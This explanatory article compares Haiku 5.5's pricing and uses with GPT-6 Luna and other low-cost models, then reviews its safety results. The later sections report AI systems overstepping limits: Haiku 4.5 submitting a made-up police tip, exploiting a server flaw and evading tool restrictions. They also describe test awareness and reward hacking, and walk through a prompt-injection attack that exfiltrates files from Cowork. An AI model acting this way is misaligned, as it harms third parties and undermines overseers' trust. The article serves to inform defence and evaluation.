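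The two models cost exactly the same until the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. These are the rates from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, as of October 12, next to Anthropic's:

| Price per million tokens | Input | Cache write | Cache read | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 | $0.10 | $0.125 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Luna, up to 272,000 | $0.10 | $0.125 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Haiku 5.5, over 100,000 | $0.50 | $0.625 | $0.05 | $2.50 |
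| Luna, over 272,000 | $0.20 | $0.25 | $0.02 | $0.75 |

The Haiku cache write price is for a cache that lasts five minutes. Anthropic and OpenAI both give a 50% discount on batch processing, charge 10% more for processing in a chosen region, and charge $10 per 1,000 web searches. OpenAI also sells a faster version of Luna at twice the price, while Anthropic has no fast mode for Haiku.

Luna's higher rates probably apply to the whole request, as Haiku's do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states this rule for the larger model, whose prices rise in the same proportions above 272,000 tokens.

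### Three prompts on both models

The table gives the cost of a single request with a 1,000-token answer and no caching. The last column assumes that Haiku's tokenizer produces 30% more tokens than Luna's from the same text. The 30% is only an illustration, taken from the difference between Haiku 5.5 and Haiku 4.5.

| Prompt | Luna | Haiku 5.5, same token count | Haiku 5.5, 30% more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
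| 50,000 tokens | 0.55 cents | 0.55 cents | 0.72 cents |
| 150,000 tokens | 1.55 cents | 7.75 cents | 10.08 cents |
| 300,000 tokens | 6.08 cents | 15.25 cents | 19.83 cents |

At 150,000 tokens, Haiku costs five times as much as Luna. At 300,000 tokens, it costs about two and a half times as much, because Luna's price has also risen by then. Willison also compared the price lists and called Luna "a much better deal" above 100,000 tokens.

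A difference in tokenizers matters most for texts just below the limit, because the extra tokens can push them over it. With 30% more tokens, a text that takes 80,000 tokens on Luna would take 104,000 on Haiku and cost 5.5 cents instead of 0.85 cents. 量子位 warns that Haiku 5.5's new tokenizer may add more than the usual 30% in tokens for code, tables and languages other than English. Customers with such material would need to count tokens on both models to compare prices accurately.

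Luna is also cheaper for long agent runs, if both models need the same number of steps. In the earlier example, an agent starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each step. Over 80 steps, with caching, the run costs about 12 cents on Luna and 41 cents on Haiku 5.5, which is in its upper tier from step 42 onward. But if Haiku could finish the job in 40 steps, the run would cost about 4.5 cents.

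### How good Luna is

OpenAI's and outside measurements of Luna disagree too. According to Franzen, Luna improves on the benchmark results of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026), an article on a technology blog, reported that Luna did worse than its predecessor in the only independent measurement published at launch. If so, Haiku 5.5's lead over Luna is less impressive, since Luna may have been cheaper than its predecessor without being better.

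Willison (2026) had a more favorable experience. GPT-5.6 Luna was already his favorite model to build applications on, and in a post on the day GPT-6 Luna was released, he describes moving a demonstration agent to the new model. He found the model fast and competent at writing database queries and small web applications. This is one developer's early impression, but his tasks are closer than most of the benchmarks to what customers do with a cheap model.

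### Other low-cost models

Several companies sell models at or near this price. The table uses list prices from September and October 2026. The short request has 6,500 tokens of input and 1,300 of output, and the calculation does not adjust for differences between tokenizers.

| Model | Developer | Input, per million | Output, per million | Short request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 Contributor | Meta | $0.10 | $0.20 | 0.09 cents |
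| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Xiaomi | $0.14 | $0.28 | 0.13 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 tokens | Anthropic | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.13 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.13 cents |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | DeepSeek | $0.15 | $0.60 | 0.18 cents |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | DeepSeek | $0.30 | $1.20 | 0.35 cents |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Google | $0.30 | $2.50 | 0.52 cents |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until December 31 | Google | $0.75 | $3.75 | 0.98 cents |
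| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | $1.40 | $4.40 | 1.48 cents |

The price for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite comes from 华尔街见闻, and the other rivals' prices come from Franzen. Meta normally charges $1.25 and $4.25 for Muse Spark 1.3. The Contributor version is discounted by more than 90%, so it presumably has conditions attached.

Haiku 5.5 is among the cheapest models per token, though not the cheapest. 量子位 points out that it costs less than DeepSeek's off-peak rate for everything except cached input. Cache reads made up half the cost of the 40-step run on Haiku 5.5, so an agent that rereads a long history many times could be cheaper to run on DeepSeek.

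Haiku 5.5 has a modest lead over the Chinese models for which Artificial Analysis gives a comparable score:

| Model, all at max effort | Intelligence Index, version 5 | Terminal-Bench-Science |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 36 | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 32 | 13% |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | |

These two Chinese models had the highest scores of any with released weights, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Customers who need to run a model themselves can't use Haiku. The number 1017 presumably refers to October 17, which would make this version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash newer than Haiku 5.5. DeepSeek's September prices may not apply to it.

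A 4-point lead at max effort could easily disappear at the default setting. If Haiku 5.5 scores about 27 at medium effort, it is behind both of these models at max effort.

量子位 also reports that Haiku 5.5 had higher benchmark scores at launch than GLM-5.3-Flash, the small version of GLM-5.3. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a higher-end model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46 on the index in October, 10 points more than Haiku 5.5. It solved 67% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, twice as many as Haiku 5.5. Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights.

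### Why verdicts on Haiku 5.5 differ

Gangwar wrote that Haiku 5.5 beats Luna on all the benchmarks Anthropic shared and comes close to Sonnet 5.5. LeMagIT, a French IT news site, concluded in *Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) that the model struggles to match Luna and its Chinese competitors on performance for the price. Both can be right, because a model can score higher than a competitor and still offer less performance for the price.

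Max effort uses far more tokens, so Haiku's scores at that setting cost more than its price per token suggests. The favorable view of Haiku combines those scores with the price per token. Since Luna has the same price per token for short prompts, Haiku's higher score then appears to cost nothing extra.

Haiku looks less attractive on cost per task, which includes those tokens. 量子位, whose article is otherwise enthusiastic, noted that Haiku 5.5's average cost per task in Artificial Analysis' tests had not reached the ideal range, despite the low API price. Long prompts also cost up to five times as much with Haiku as with Luna, which further supports LeMagIT's view.

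For prompts below 100,000 tokens, the disagreement is about how many tokens each model needs to complete a task. On OSWorld, Haiku 5.5 succeeds in 72.4% of attempts at max effort and Luna in 48.9%. Haiku can therefore cost up to 48% more per attempt without costing more per completed task. On Terminal-Bench, using Anthropic's scores, it can cost up to 2.4 times as much per attempt as Luna.

Haiku's costs on OSWorld are known, so it is possible to calculate what Luna would have to cost to be the better choice:

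- **Under about 8 cents per attempt:** Luna is cheaper per completed task than Haiku at either low or max effort.
- **Between 8 and 41 cents:** Luna is cheaper than Haiku at max effort but more expensive than Haiku at low effort.
- **Over 41 cents:** Haiku is cheaper at both levels.

Anthropic's score table doesn't list a cost for Luna, so it doesn't show which case applies. The calculation also leaves out the cost of a failure, which can be much more than a few cents.

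For simple work, such as sorting emails, both models may be accurate enough at low effort. They would then cost about the same, and the choice would depend on speed, the tokenizer and how much work it takes to switch. For documents of 100,000 to 272,000 tokens, Luna is the first choice unless Haiku is much more accurate in tests on the customer's own documents.

### The price war

Willison used the phrase "a new price war" on September 22, when Anthropic and OpenAI released new models about an hour apart. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cost 20% less per token than Opus 5, and its cache reads cost 60% less. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Sol, its mid-priced model, at half the promotional price of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Luna cost 50% less than GPT-5.6 Luna for input and 58% less for output.

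Willison wondered at the time whether Haiku could become competitive again, since Haiku 4.5 cost ten times as much as Luna. On July 30, OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). This implies an earlier price of about $1 and $6, slightly more than Haiku 4.5's $1 and $5. OpenAI lowered the price of its cheapest current model by about 90% in two steps over eight weeks, and Anthropic made a cut of the same size in one step on October 7.

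Chinese competition contributed to this. Axios reported that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had increased the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to show that their models were worth the extra cost. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, OpenAI gave a technical explanation for its July price cuts, arguing that more capable models help its technical team find further improvements, which lower costs. The two explanations are compatible, because competition gives a company a reason to pass on the savings from greater efficiency.

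OpenAI first responded to Haiku 5.5 by giving users another "reset card", according to 量子位. The card is apparently a voucher that restores a subscriber's usage allowance. Five days after the release of Haiku 5.5, OpenAI had not cut Luna's price, which was still $0.10 and $0.50.

OpenAI and Anthropic competed more closely on cache prices. OpenAI cut the price of a million cached tokens on its mid-priced model from $0.20 for GPT-6 Sol in September to $0.10 for GPT-6.1 Sol by October 12. Anthropic made the same reduction on Sonnet 5.5.

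In September, Willison noted that the price war affected only the models below GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. By December, the most expensive models had become cheaper too. Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, and OpenAI's *Compare models* listed the company's most capable model at the same price on December 4. Anthropic charged less for cache reads, at $0.20 per million tokens compared with OpenAI's $0.40.

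Google, by contrast, has announced that it will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on January 1, 2027, to $1.50 for input and $7.50 for output. The short request in the table would then cost 15 times as much on Gemini 3.8 Flash as on Haiku 5.5 or Luna.

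## High-volume work, subagents and what early customers measured

Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 mainly for short, clearly defined jobs that a company repeats thousands or millions of times. These are the main ones:

| Job | What the model has to do | A mistake that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Choose a label from a fixed list | Ordinary messages under a rare label |
| Extraction | Copy names, dates or amounts from a text | A plausible value that isn't in the text |
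| Routing | Choose which model or team handles a request | A hard question for a weak model |
| Summarization | Shorten a text without changing its meaning | A missing exception |
| Compaction | Summarize an agent's history so it can continue | A lost instruction |
| Live support | Answer quickly and follow company rules | A false reassurance |
| Form filling | Click and type through many screens | A wrong value in a submitted form |

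### Sorting, extracting and routing

A small model can do well at classification and extraction because the prompt contains everything it needs and the answer is short. Requests are also independent, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the next. Digital Matters' *Claude Haiku 5.5 Costs $0.10 per Million Tokens* (2026) recommends moving classification and tagging to the new model first.

High accuracy can still give poor results when one category is rare. Suppose that 1 in 200 emails reports an emergency, and the model labels 98% of emergencies and 98% of ordinary emails correctly. Out of 10,000 emails, it finds 49 of the 50 emergencies but also marks 199 ordinary messages as emergencies, so about four out of five alarms are false.

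Extraction is easier to check because ordinary software can confirm that an amount appears in the original text or that a date exists. Allowing an answer such as "not stated" helps, since the model may otherwise fill a required field with a guess.

Routing saves money when most requests are easy. A 1,500-token question with a 500-token answer costs 0.8 cents on Sonnet 5.5 and 1.6 cents on Opus 5.5. With reasoning off, Haiku 5.5 can choose between them for less than 0.02 cents. If it sends 70% of the questions to Sonnet, the average cost, including routing, is about 1.06 cents, a third less than using Opus for everything. Doubtful cases should go to Opus, because sending an easy question there wastes 0.8 cents, while sending a hard one to Sonnet may produce a wrong answer.

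### Summaries and compaction

An omission from a summary is hard to notice without reading the original. This matters most in compaction, because the agent continues with only the summary. If the user said not to touch a certain file and the summary leaves that out, the agent may later edit the file.

Haiku isn't always the cheapest model for this job either. Agents usually need compaction when their history is long, and long prompts put Haiku in its upper price tier. The table shows the cost of a 2,000-token summary of a Sonnet 5.5 agent's history:

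| History | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5, history cached | Sonnet 5.5, cache expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 tokens | 1.0 cent | 2.9 cents | 20 cents |
| 150,000 tokens | 8.0 cents | 3.5 cents | 32 cents |

While the cache is valid, Sonnet can summarize its own 150,000-token history for less than half what Haiku would cost. For shorter histories, Haiku saves about 2 cents, which is little compared with the cost of an agent redoing its work.

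### Live support and browser work

A support chatbot has to answer quickly and keep to company policy when a customer objects. Haiku 4.5 had trouble keeping to policy. Adelante's *haiku-4.5 For Customer Support Agents* describes 162 simulated cases in which a customer pushed back for up to eight turns and a separate model graded the result. Haiku 4.5 ranked near the bottom. It resolved almost every case, but it reshipped or replaced orders on demand and told a customer that a package had arrived the day before when it had only just shipped.

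Haiku 5.5 may do better or worse. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists "system prompt adherence in chatbots" among its differences from Haiku 4.5, so companies need to retest their support instructions. A refund limit in the company's own software would help with either model. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the new model also has weaknesses in conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, which can come up in a support chat.

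Anthropic gives two different recommendations for browser work. Its product page suggests Haiku 5.5 for repetitive form filling, data entry and moving information between applications. Osmani recommends starting computer use and image-heavy work on Opus 5.5, because these jobs involve long runs over many screenshots.

The length and variety of the job probably explain the difference. If an agent fills in the same ten fields a thousand times, the developer can test that form and have software check the values before the agent submits them. On an unfamiliar website, the agent must work out what to do at each step, and an early mistake can ruin the rest of the run. Haiku 5.5 scored 72.4% on OSWorld at max effort, which is too low for unsupervised work that is hard to undo. Web pages also expose the agent to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text.

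### How the subagent pattern works

A subagent is an agent that handles one part of a larger job for a stronger model. Rogo, which makes AI software for finance, uses Haiku 5.5 this way, according to 华尔街见闻. When a larger model prepares a financial presentation, a Haiku 5.5 subagent finds the revenue figure for one of the slides in a company's 10-K (the annual report that US public companies file with the regulator) and returns it to the larger model.

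In general, the work goes like this:

1. **Plan.** The larger model breaks the job into parts and decides which ones a smaller model can do.
2. **Hand over.** It writes a short, bounded task, for example to find the 2025 revenue of one division in a particular filing, in millions of dollars.
3. **Search.** The subagent starts a new conversation with only this task and the tools it needs. It can read many pages without adding them to the larger model's history.
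4. **Return.** It sends back a short result, ideally with the page number and the sentence or table row that contains the figure.
5. **Check.** The larger model compares the result with the task and with what it already knows. It then uses the figure or asks again.

Much of the saving comes from step 3. Suppose the filing is 80,000 tokens long. If Opus 5.5 reads it directly, caching it costs 40 cents and rereading it over 20 further steps costs 1.6 cents each time, for a total of 72 cents. Haiku 5.5 can read the same filing once for 0.8 cents, and Opus adds only a short task and a short answer to its history. With a 120,000-token filing, Haiku would cost 6 cents, still far less than Opus.

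Subagents can also run at the same time. If a presentation needs figures from ten filings, the larger model can assign each filing to its own subagent, and the wait is only as long as the slowest one takes.

Claude Code already worked this way with the previous model, Haiku 4.5. Catherine Wu, a product manager for the tool, said Haiku 4.5 ran its Explore subagent, which gathers information about a codebase. When users selected Haiku 4.5 as their main model, Claude Code used Sonnet 4.5 for planning and Haiku 4.5 to carry out the plan. Claude Code switched its default Haiku model to Haiku 5.5 on release day, according to Digital Matters.

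### Where errors enter and who catches them

Osmani recommends Haiku 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5 for subagents that search files, read logs or summarize, because "wrong answers are cheap to spot" and the main model makes the judgment calls. This is true of some errors, such as a revenue figure that is a thousand times too large. Similarly, if a subagent names a file that doesn't exist, the main model gets an error when it tries to open it.

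Other errors look just like correct answers:

- **An unclear task:** The larger model asks for "revenue" but needs the revenue of one division. Haiku returns the company's total, which is a correct answer to the wrong question.
- **A wrong reading:** Haiku takes the figure from the previous year's column. It has the right size and units, so the larger model has little reason to doubt it.
- **An incomplete search:** Haiku reports that a filing mentions no lawsuits. The larger model can only confirm this by searching the filing again.

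Asking for the source sentence or table row helps with the first two. Software can check that the quoted text appears in the filing, and the larger model can check that it refers to the right division and year. A second Haiku run is cheap, but it may repeat the same mistake.

Small error rates matter when a job has many parts. If Haiku gets 95% of figures right, a presentation with 40 figures has a 13% chance of being error-free. If the larger model catches four out of five mistakes, the chance rises to 67%, so a person still has to review the figures that matter.

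### What four customers reported

Anthropic published feedback from customers who tried Haiku 5.5 before its release. 华尔街见闻 describes the results of four of them:

| Customer | What it tested | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaSense | 400 questions about documents | Haiku 4.5 | 0.84 against 0.76 |
| Box | Internal evaluation | Haiku 4.5 | 11 points higher, about 50% lower latency |
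| Asana | Tasks for its AI Teammates agent | The model it was using | Over 30% lower latency per task |
| Rogo | Finding figures in filings | No figures | Good balance of accuracy, speed and price |

AlphaSense's result is the most informative because the company reported the sample size and named the comparison model. It used 400 questions for Ask in Document, a feature that answers specific questions about one or a few documents and makes about 8 million model calls a week. Assuming scores range from 0 to 1, the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.028 with that many questions. The gain of 0.08 is almost three times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

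AlphaSense's scoring method is less clear. If 0.84 means 84% of the answers were correct, and the test questions were typical, Haiku 5.5 would still give about 1.3 million wrong answers a week, compared with about 1.9 million for Haiku 4.5.

Box, which sells software for managing company documents, considers the model suitable for large volumes of cost reports, financial summaries and periodic reviews. It did not publish its full evaluation criteria, so the 11-point rise is hard to interpret. On a 100-point scale, going from 40 to 51 would leave most errors in place, while going from 85 to 96 would remove almost three quarters of them.

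Asana, a maker of project management software, tested Haiku 5.5 on bug triage, project setup and searches for high-risk or overdue work. Aaron Vinh, an engineer there, reported "up to 2.5x faster inference per agent turn" in a statement that Pogorelec quotes in full. Each task as a whole took over 30% less time. The two figures are consistent if the old model accounted for about half of the original task time and the rest was spent on steps such as database searches, which a faster model doesn't speed up. Vinh didn't name the old model or give any measure of accuracy, so the result is evidence only about speed.

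Anthropic chose which customer results to publish, so disappointing ones were unlikely to appear in the announcement. 华尔街见闻 also cautions that the workloads, comparison models and criteria differ. Its account gives no effort levels, which makes the speed and quality results hard to reproduce. None of the four results compares Haiku 5.5 with GPT-6 Luna, the obvious alternative at the same price.

Outside writers have added little about everyday use. Willison tried the model on a drawing, and Aleinikov calculated monthly costs from list prices rather than from a running application.

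### The weekly bill for 8 million calls

The following example uses AlphaSense's call volume to show what the price cut can mean for a large customer. It assumes 8,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens per call, with no reasoning, caching or negotiated discount. The token counts are not AlphaSense's figures. The same text takes fewer tokens on Haiku 4.5 because it uses an older tokenizer.

| Weekly cost | Haiku 5.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
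|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $6,400 | $49,200 | $128,000 |
| Output | $800 | $6,200 | $16,000 |
| Total | $7,200 | $55,400 | $144,000 |

Moving from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 would save about $48,000 a week, or $2.5 million a year. If Haiku 5.5 wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning per call, its bill would rise by $4,000 a week.

If the feature sent 120,000-token documents instead of 8,000-token extracts, the weekly bill on Haiku 5.5 would be about $484,000. Selecting the relevant passages before calling the model would therefore save far more than turning off reasoning. If users asked three questions in quick succession about the same extract, caching would roughly halve the input cost.

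### When to use a larger model

Osmani recommends these starting points:

| Task | Model | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, routing, tagging, high-volume extraction | Haiku 5.5 | medium |
| Simple chat at high volume | Haiku 5.5 | low or medium |
| Other chat | Sonnet 5.5 | low or medium |
| Bug fixes and features with a clear specification | Sonnet 5.5 | medium, high if harder |
| Repeated agent tasks, such as reviews or drafts | Sonnet 5.5 | medium |
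| Everyday engineering and debugging | Opus 5.5 | medium, then high |
| Computer use and image-heavy work | Opus 5.5 | medium |

A task can be precisely defined and still be difficult enough to warrant Opus 5.5. Osmani gives the example of moving software to a new system. He recommends trying a different effort level before changing models, but more effort can't supply knowledge or skill that a model lacks.

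Whether a larger model is worth its price also depends on the consequences of a mistake. In the weekly example, Sonnet 5.5 costs 1.71 cents more per call than Haiku 5.5. If Sonnet answered five more questions per hundred correctly, each additional correct answer would cost 34 cents. That is cheap if an analyst would otherwise spend ten minutes finding the error, but expensive for a product tag that hardly anyone reads.

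Developers can also retry failed requests on Sonnet instead of at a higher effort level. If 10% of the 8 million calls needed a second attempt, the weekly bill would be about $21,600 instead of $144,000. Software could trigger the retry when, for example, a quoted sentence isn't in the document. According to Aleinikov, the larger model doesn't have to start from nothing, because Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 can read Haiku 5.5's existing reasoning on Anthropic's API and Google Cloud.

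## Safety tests and safeguards

In Anthropic's tests, Haiku 5.5 refused more malicious requests and fewer harmless ones than Haiku 4.5. It is also harder to hijack with hidden instructions than any earlier Haiku, although Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did better on one test of this. Anthropic publishes its safety results in the model's system card, and Pogorelec reports the main figures.

Some of these figures measure what the model can do, some measure what it tends to do, and some measure what the safeguards around it block. For example, if the request is for a program that secretly monitors someone's phone, capability is whether Haiku 5.5 could write a working one, and behavior is whether it agrees to try. If it agrees, a safeguard outside the model, such as a classifier that checks the conversation, may still block the answer.

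Fable and Mythos make the difference clear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards.

### Harmful and harmless requests

Anthropic sent Haiku 5.5 harmful requests and also harmless questions about sensitive topics. They covered weapons, extremism, surveillance, child safety, mental health and elections.

| | Haiku 5.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
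|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful requests | 99.71% | |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.82% | 3.05% |

In testing, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave harmful answers to about 0.29% of harmful requests. It refused 0.82% of harmless ones, compared with 3.05% for Haiku 4.5. The harmless requests were all on sensitive topics, so the refusal rate for ordinary work such as sorting invoices should be much lower.

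Anthropic ran this test with a near-final version of the Claude apps' system prompt. Software that uses the API gets only the instructions its developer writes. The 99.71% is therefore a better guide to how the model behaves in the Claude apps than in another company's chatbot.

The lack of a system prompt may matter most in long conversations. In a second set of tests, a simulated user steered the model toward a harmful outcome over many messages, each of which might look acceptable alone. Haiku 5.5 did better than its predecessor on influence operations and on tracking and surveillance, but it did worse on weapons when Anthropic tested it through the API with no system prompt.

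This is a bigger concern for a public chatbot than for a program that labels emails, because its users can keep pressing the model. A developer who runs a public chatbot on Haiku 5.5 should at least write a system prompt and test the chatbot in long conversations.

Anthropic also found that the model still has weaknesses in sensitive conversations, including those about self-harm and eating disorders. These are hard for any model because the right answer depends on who is asking. A question about low-calorie meals is usually safe to answer, but not if the user mentioned ten messages earlier that they had stopped eating. Anthropic advises API developers to add their own safeguards. For example, a support service could pass such conversations to a person.

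The tests left out Anthropic's real-time probes and monitoring, which might stop some of the harmful answers in actual use.

### Malicious coding and computer-use requests

Anthropic also tested the model as an agent that writes code or operates a computer:

| Malicious requests refused | Haiku 5.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| In Claude Code | 84.3% | 66.6% |
| In computer use | about 82.6% | 58.9% |

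The coding requests included malware, support for DDoS attacks (which flood a website with traffic until it fails) and software for monitoring people without their consent. The computer-use requests included surveillance and unauthorized data collection. The share of requests the model failed to refuse fell by more than half on both tests, from 33.4% to 15.7% in coding and from 41.1% to 17.4% in computer use.

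These rates are far below 99.71%, but the tests use different requests and count different things. Malicious coding jobs are probably also harder to recognize. A program that records keystrokes looks much the same whether a company installs it on its own test machines or a stalker installs it on a partner's laptop.

A model could score 100% here by refusing everything, so it also matters whether it helps with legitimate work. Haiku 5.5 also helped with more of the permitted security tasks than Haiku 4.5 did, such as analyzing the results of a penetration test, an authorized attack meant to find weaknesses in a system.

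On the computer-use test, Haiku 5.5 refused more malicious requests than either Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 helps to explain the gap with Opus. Of the models compared there, Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate and refused malicious ones at the lowest, so it is more willing to help in general, including with some requests it should refuse.

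Willingness to help with harmful requests is also more dangerous in a more capable model. If Haiku 5.5 agrees to build malware, the malware may not work.

### How prompt injection works

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts instructions in a web page or email that the model reads, so the attack doesn't require a malicious user. The model receives the user's request and the page as one sequence of tokens. Training teaches it to obey the user and treat the page only as information, but nothing guarantees that it will.

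VentureBeat describes an attack that the security firm PromptArmor tested on Cowork, an Anthropic tool that lets Claude work with a user's files:

1. The user connects Cowork to a folder that contains confidential data.
2. The attacker plants a file in the folder, disguised as a harmless "skill" document, with hidden instructions in it.
3. Claude reads the file and follows the instructions.
4. It sends private data out through the address of Anthropic's own API, which the tool's sandbox allows.

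The attack worked on a Claude Haiku model and on Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, so paying for a larger model would not have protected the user. A stricter limit on where Claude could send data might have protected them.

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, objected to Anthropic's advice that Cowork users watch for suspicious actions. He thought it unfair to ask that of people who aren't programmers.

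### Why the price makes it matter more

Companies can run far more untrusted text through a cheap model than they would pay to run through a large one. A company that has Haiku 5.5 read a million web pages a day, at 5,000 tokens each, would pay $500 a day for input, compared with $10,000 for Sonnet 5.5 and $20,000 for Opus 5.5. If one page in 10,000 contains an attack and 1% of attacks succeed, about one attack would succeed each day. At a thousand pages a day, one success would take almost three years on average.

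The low price also helps attackers. Trying 10,000 versions of an attack on Haiku 5.5 costs about $3 if each attempt uses 2,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens.

### Results against prompt injection

Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 with adaptive attackers, which change their approach in response to what the model does, because developers can train a model to resist a fixed list of attacks. In coding and computer-use environments, Haiku 5.5 resisted these attackers about as well as Anthropic's frontier models did, according to Pogorelec.

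Claude Haiku 5.5 did less well on a separate benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security startup, where it was less resistant to attacks than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Most of its remaining vulnerability was in graphical computer use.

Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions with cash prizes. If the benchmark uses those attacks, the difference may be due to human contestants finding tricks that Anthropic's attackers missed. The Gray Swan result deserves more weight for anyone planning a browser agent, because it shows a weakness in the kind of work that Anthropic recommends the model for, and browser agents constantly read pages that strangers wrote.

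Anthropic reported the adaptive results with and without its prompt-injection probes, which check for signs of an attack. The results without probes show how well the model resists attacks by itself, while the others show how well the model and probes work together.

Developers can limit the damage from a successful attack by restricting what the agent can do. If an agent can only read pages and return a label, an attacker can make it return the wrong label but can't use it to email files. A subagent is riskier because its answer can pass an attacker's text to the larger model. Asking the subagent for a figure and a page number instead of a free-form report reduces this risk.

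### How an alignment assessment works

Misuse tests and prompt-injection tests involve someone who wants to cause harm. An alignment assessment also covers harmful behavior that nobody asked for, such as deceiving a user or hiding a mistake.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from 2025, shows what such an assessment includes. The main part is an automated behavioral audit, which generally works like this:

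1. A researcher writes a short "seed" instruction, for example to find out whether the model will cover up an error in a company's accounts.
2. Another AI model, the auditor, turns the seed into a scenario. It plays the user and makes up the results of any tools.
3. A realism filter reduces the number of scenarios that look staged.
4. A judge model reads the conversations and scores them for behaviors such as deception or cooperation with misuse.
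5. Researchers compare the scores with those of other models.

For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic also used reports from employees who had tried the model, automated monitoring of early Claude Code use, and a review of the model's behavior during training. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety research organization, ran their own tests.

Anthropic reports that Haiku 5.5 showed far fewer misaligned behaviors than Haiku 4.5. Such a comparison is most informative when both models face the same scenarios. Even then, it provides little evidence about situations the auditor didn't think of, or about how the new model behaves outside tests if it is better at noticing when it is being tested.

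### The problem of test awareness

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of the scenarios it takes to be real and in none of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes a quarter of the scenarios, the measured rate is 3%. If its successor recognizes three quarters of them, the measured rate drops to 1%, even though both models behave the same in real situations.

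Anthropic's earlier system cards had included tests with three kinds of extreme scenario, designed to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for financial crimes. Anthropic withheld the full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model often said, in all three kinds of scenario, that it was being tested (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2025). The suite consisted of many similar variants, so Anthropic expected the model to be suspicious even when it didn't say so, and did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real emergency.

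When a model says it suspects a test, researchers can set that conversation aside and check whether the model behaves worse in the rest. Unspoken suspicion is harder to find. One approach is to suppress the internal signals associated with it and check whether misbehavior increases.

Test awareness is still a problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, two months before Haiku 5.5 came out, lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The improvement over Haiku 4.5 is probably real, since the new model also refuses more malicious requests, but its size is uncertain.

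### Haiku 4.5's safety record

In the automated assessment, Haiku 4.5 had a lower overall rate of misaligned behavior than Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, by a statistically significant margin. Anthropic called it "by this metric, our safest model yet". The model's *System Card* (2025) also covered its tendency to "reward hack", or find shortcuts that pass a test without doing the work.

A year later, the same model submitted a made-up witness tip to the Philadelphia Police Department, which no such score would have predicted. Anthropic had asked Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved killing and had a police tip form. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the model claimed to remember seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The model left the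 name and contact fields blank.

A filter marked the tip as spam, so the police never investigated it. Haiku 4.5's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the release of Haiku 5.5, lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. The others were:

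- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the cases involved the websites of US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

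The police tip is still a useful warning for Haiku 5.5 customers, because Anthropic recommends the new model for filling in forms. Haiku 4.5 treated a real form as practice material, even though no one had attacked it or asked it for anything harmful. A list of forbidden actions will always miss something, so it is safer to list the forms an agent may submit and have ordinary software block all others.

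### What the model can do in a cyberattack

Anthropic measured Haiku 5.5's hacking ability with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. One evaluation required the model to complete operations with several stages:

| Model | Multi-stage challenges completed |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 (pre-release version) | 3.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 67.6% |

Long chains of steps make differences between models look large. If an operation had ten steps and any failure ended it, a model that got each step right 70% of the time would finish about 3% of operations, while one that did so 93% of the time would finish about 48%. Haiku 5.5 may therefore be useful for single steps even though it rarely completes a whole operation.

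A second test used known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Haiku 5.5 achieved arbitrary code execution, the ability to run commands of its choice, in 4 of 410 runs (about 1%). On ExploitGym, another cybersecurity test, it did better than the older and larger Sonnet 5 but much worse than the other 5.5 models.

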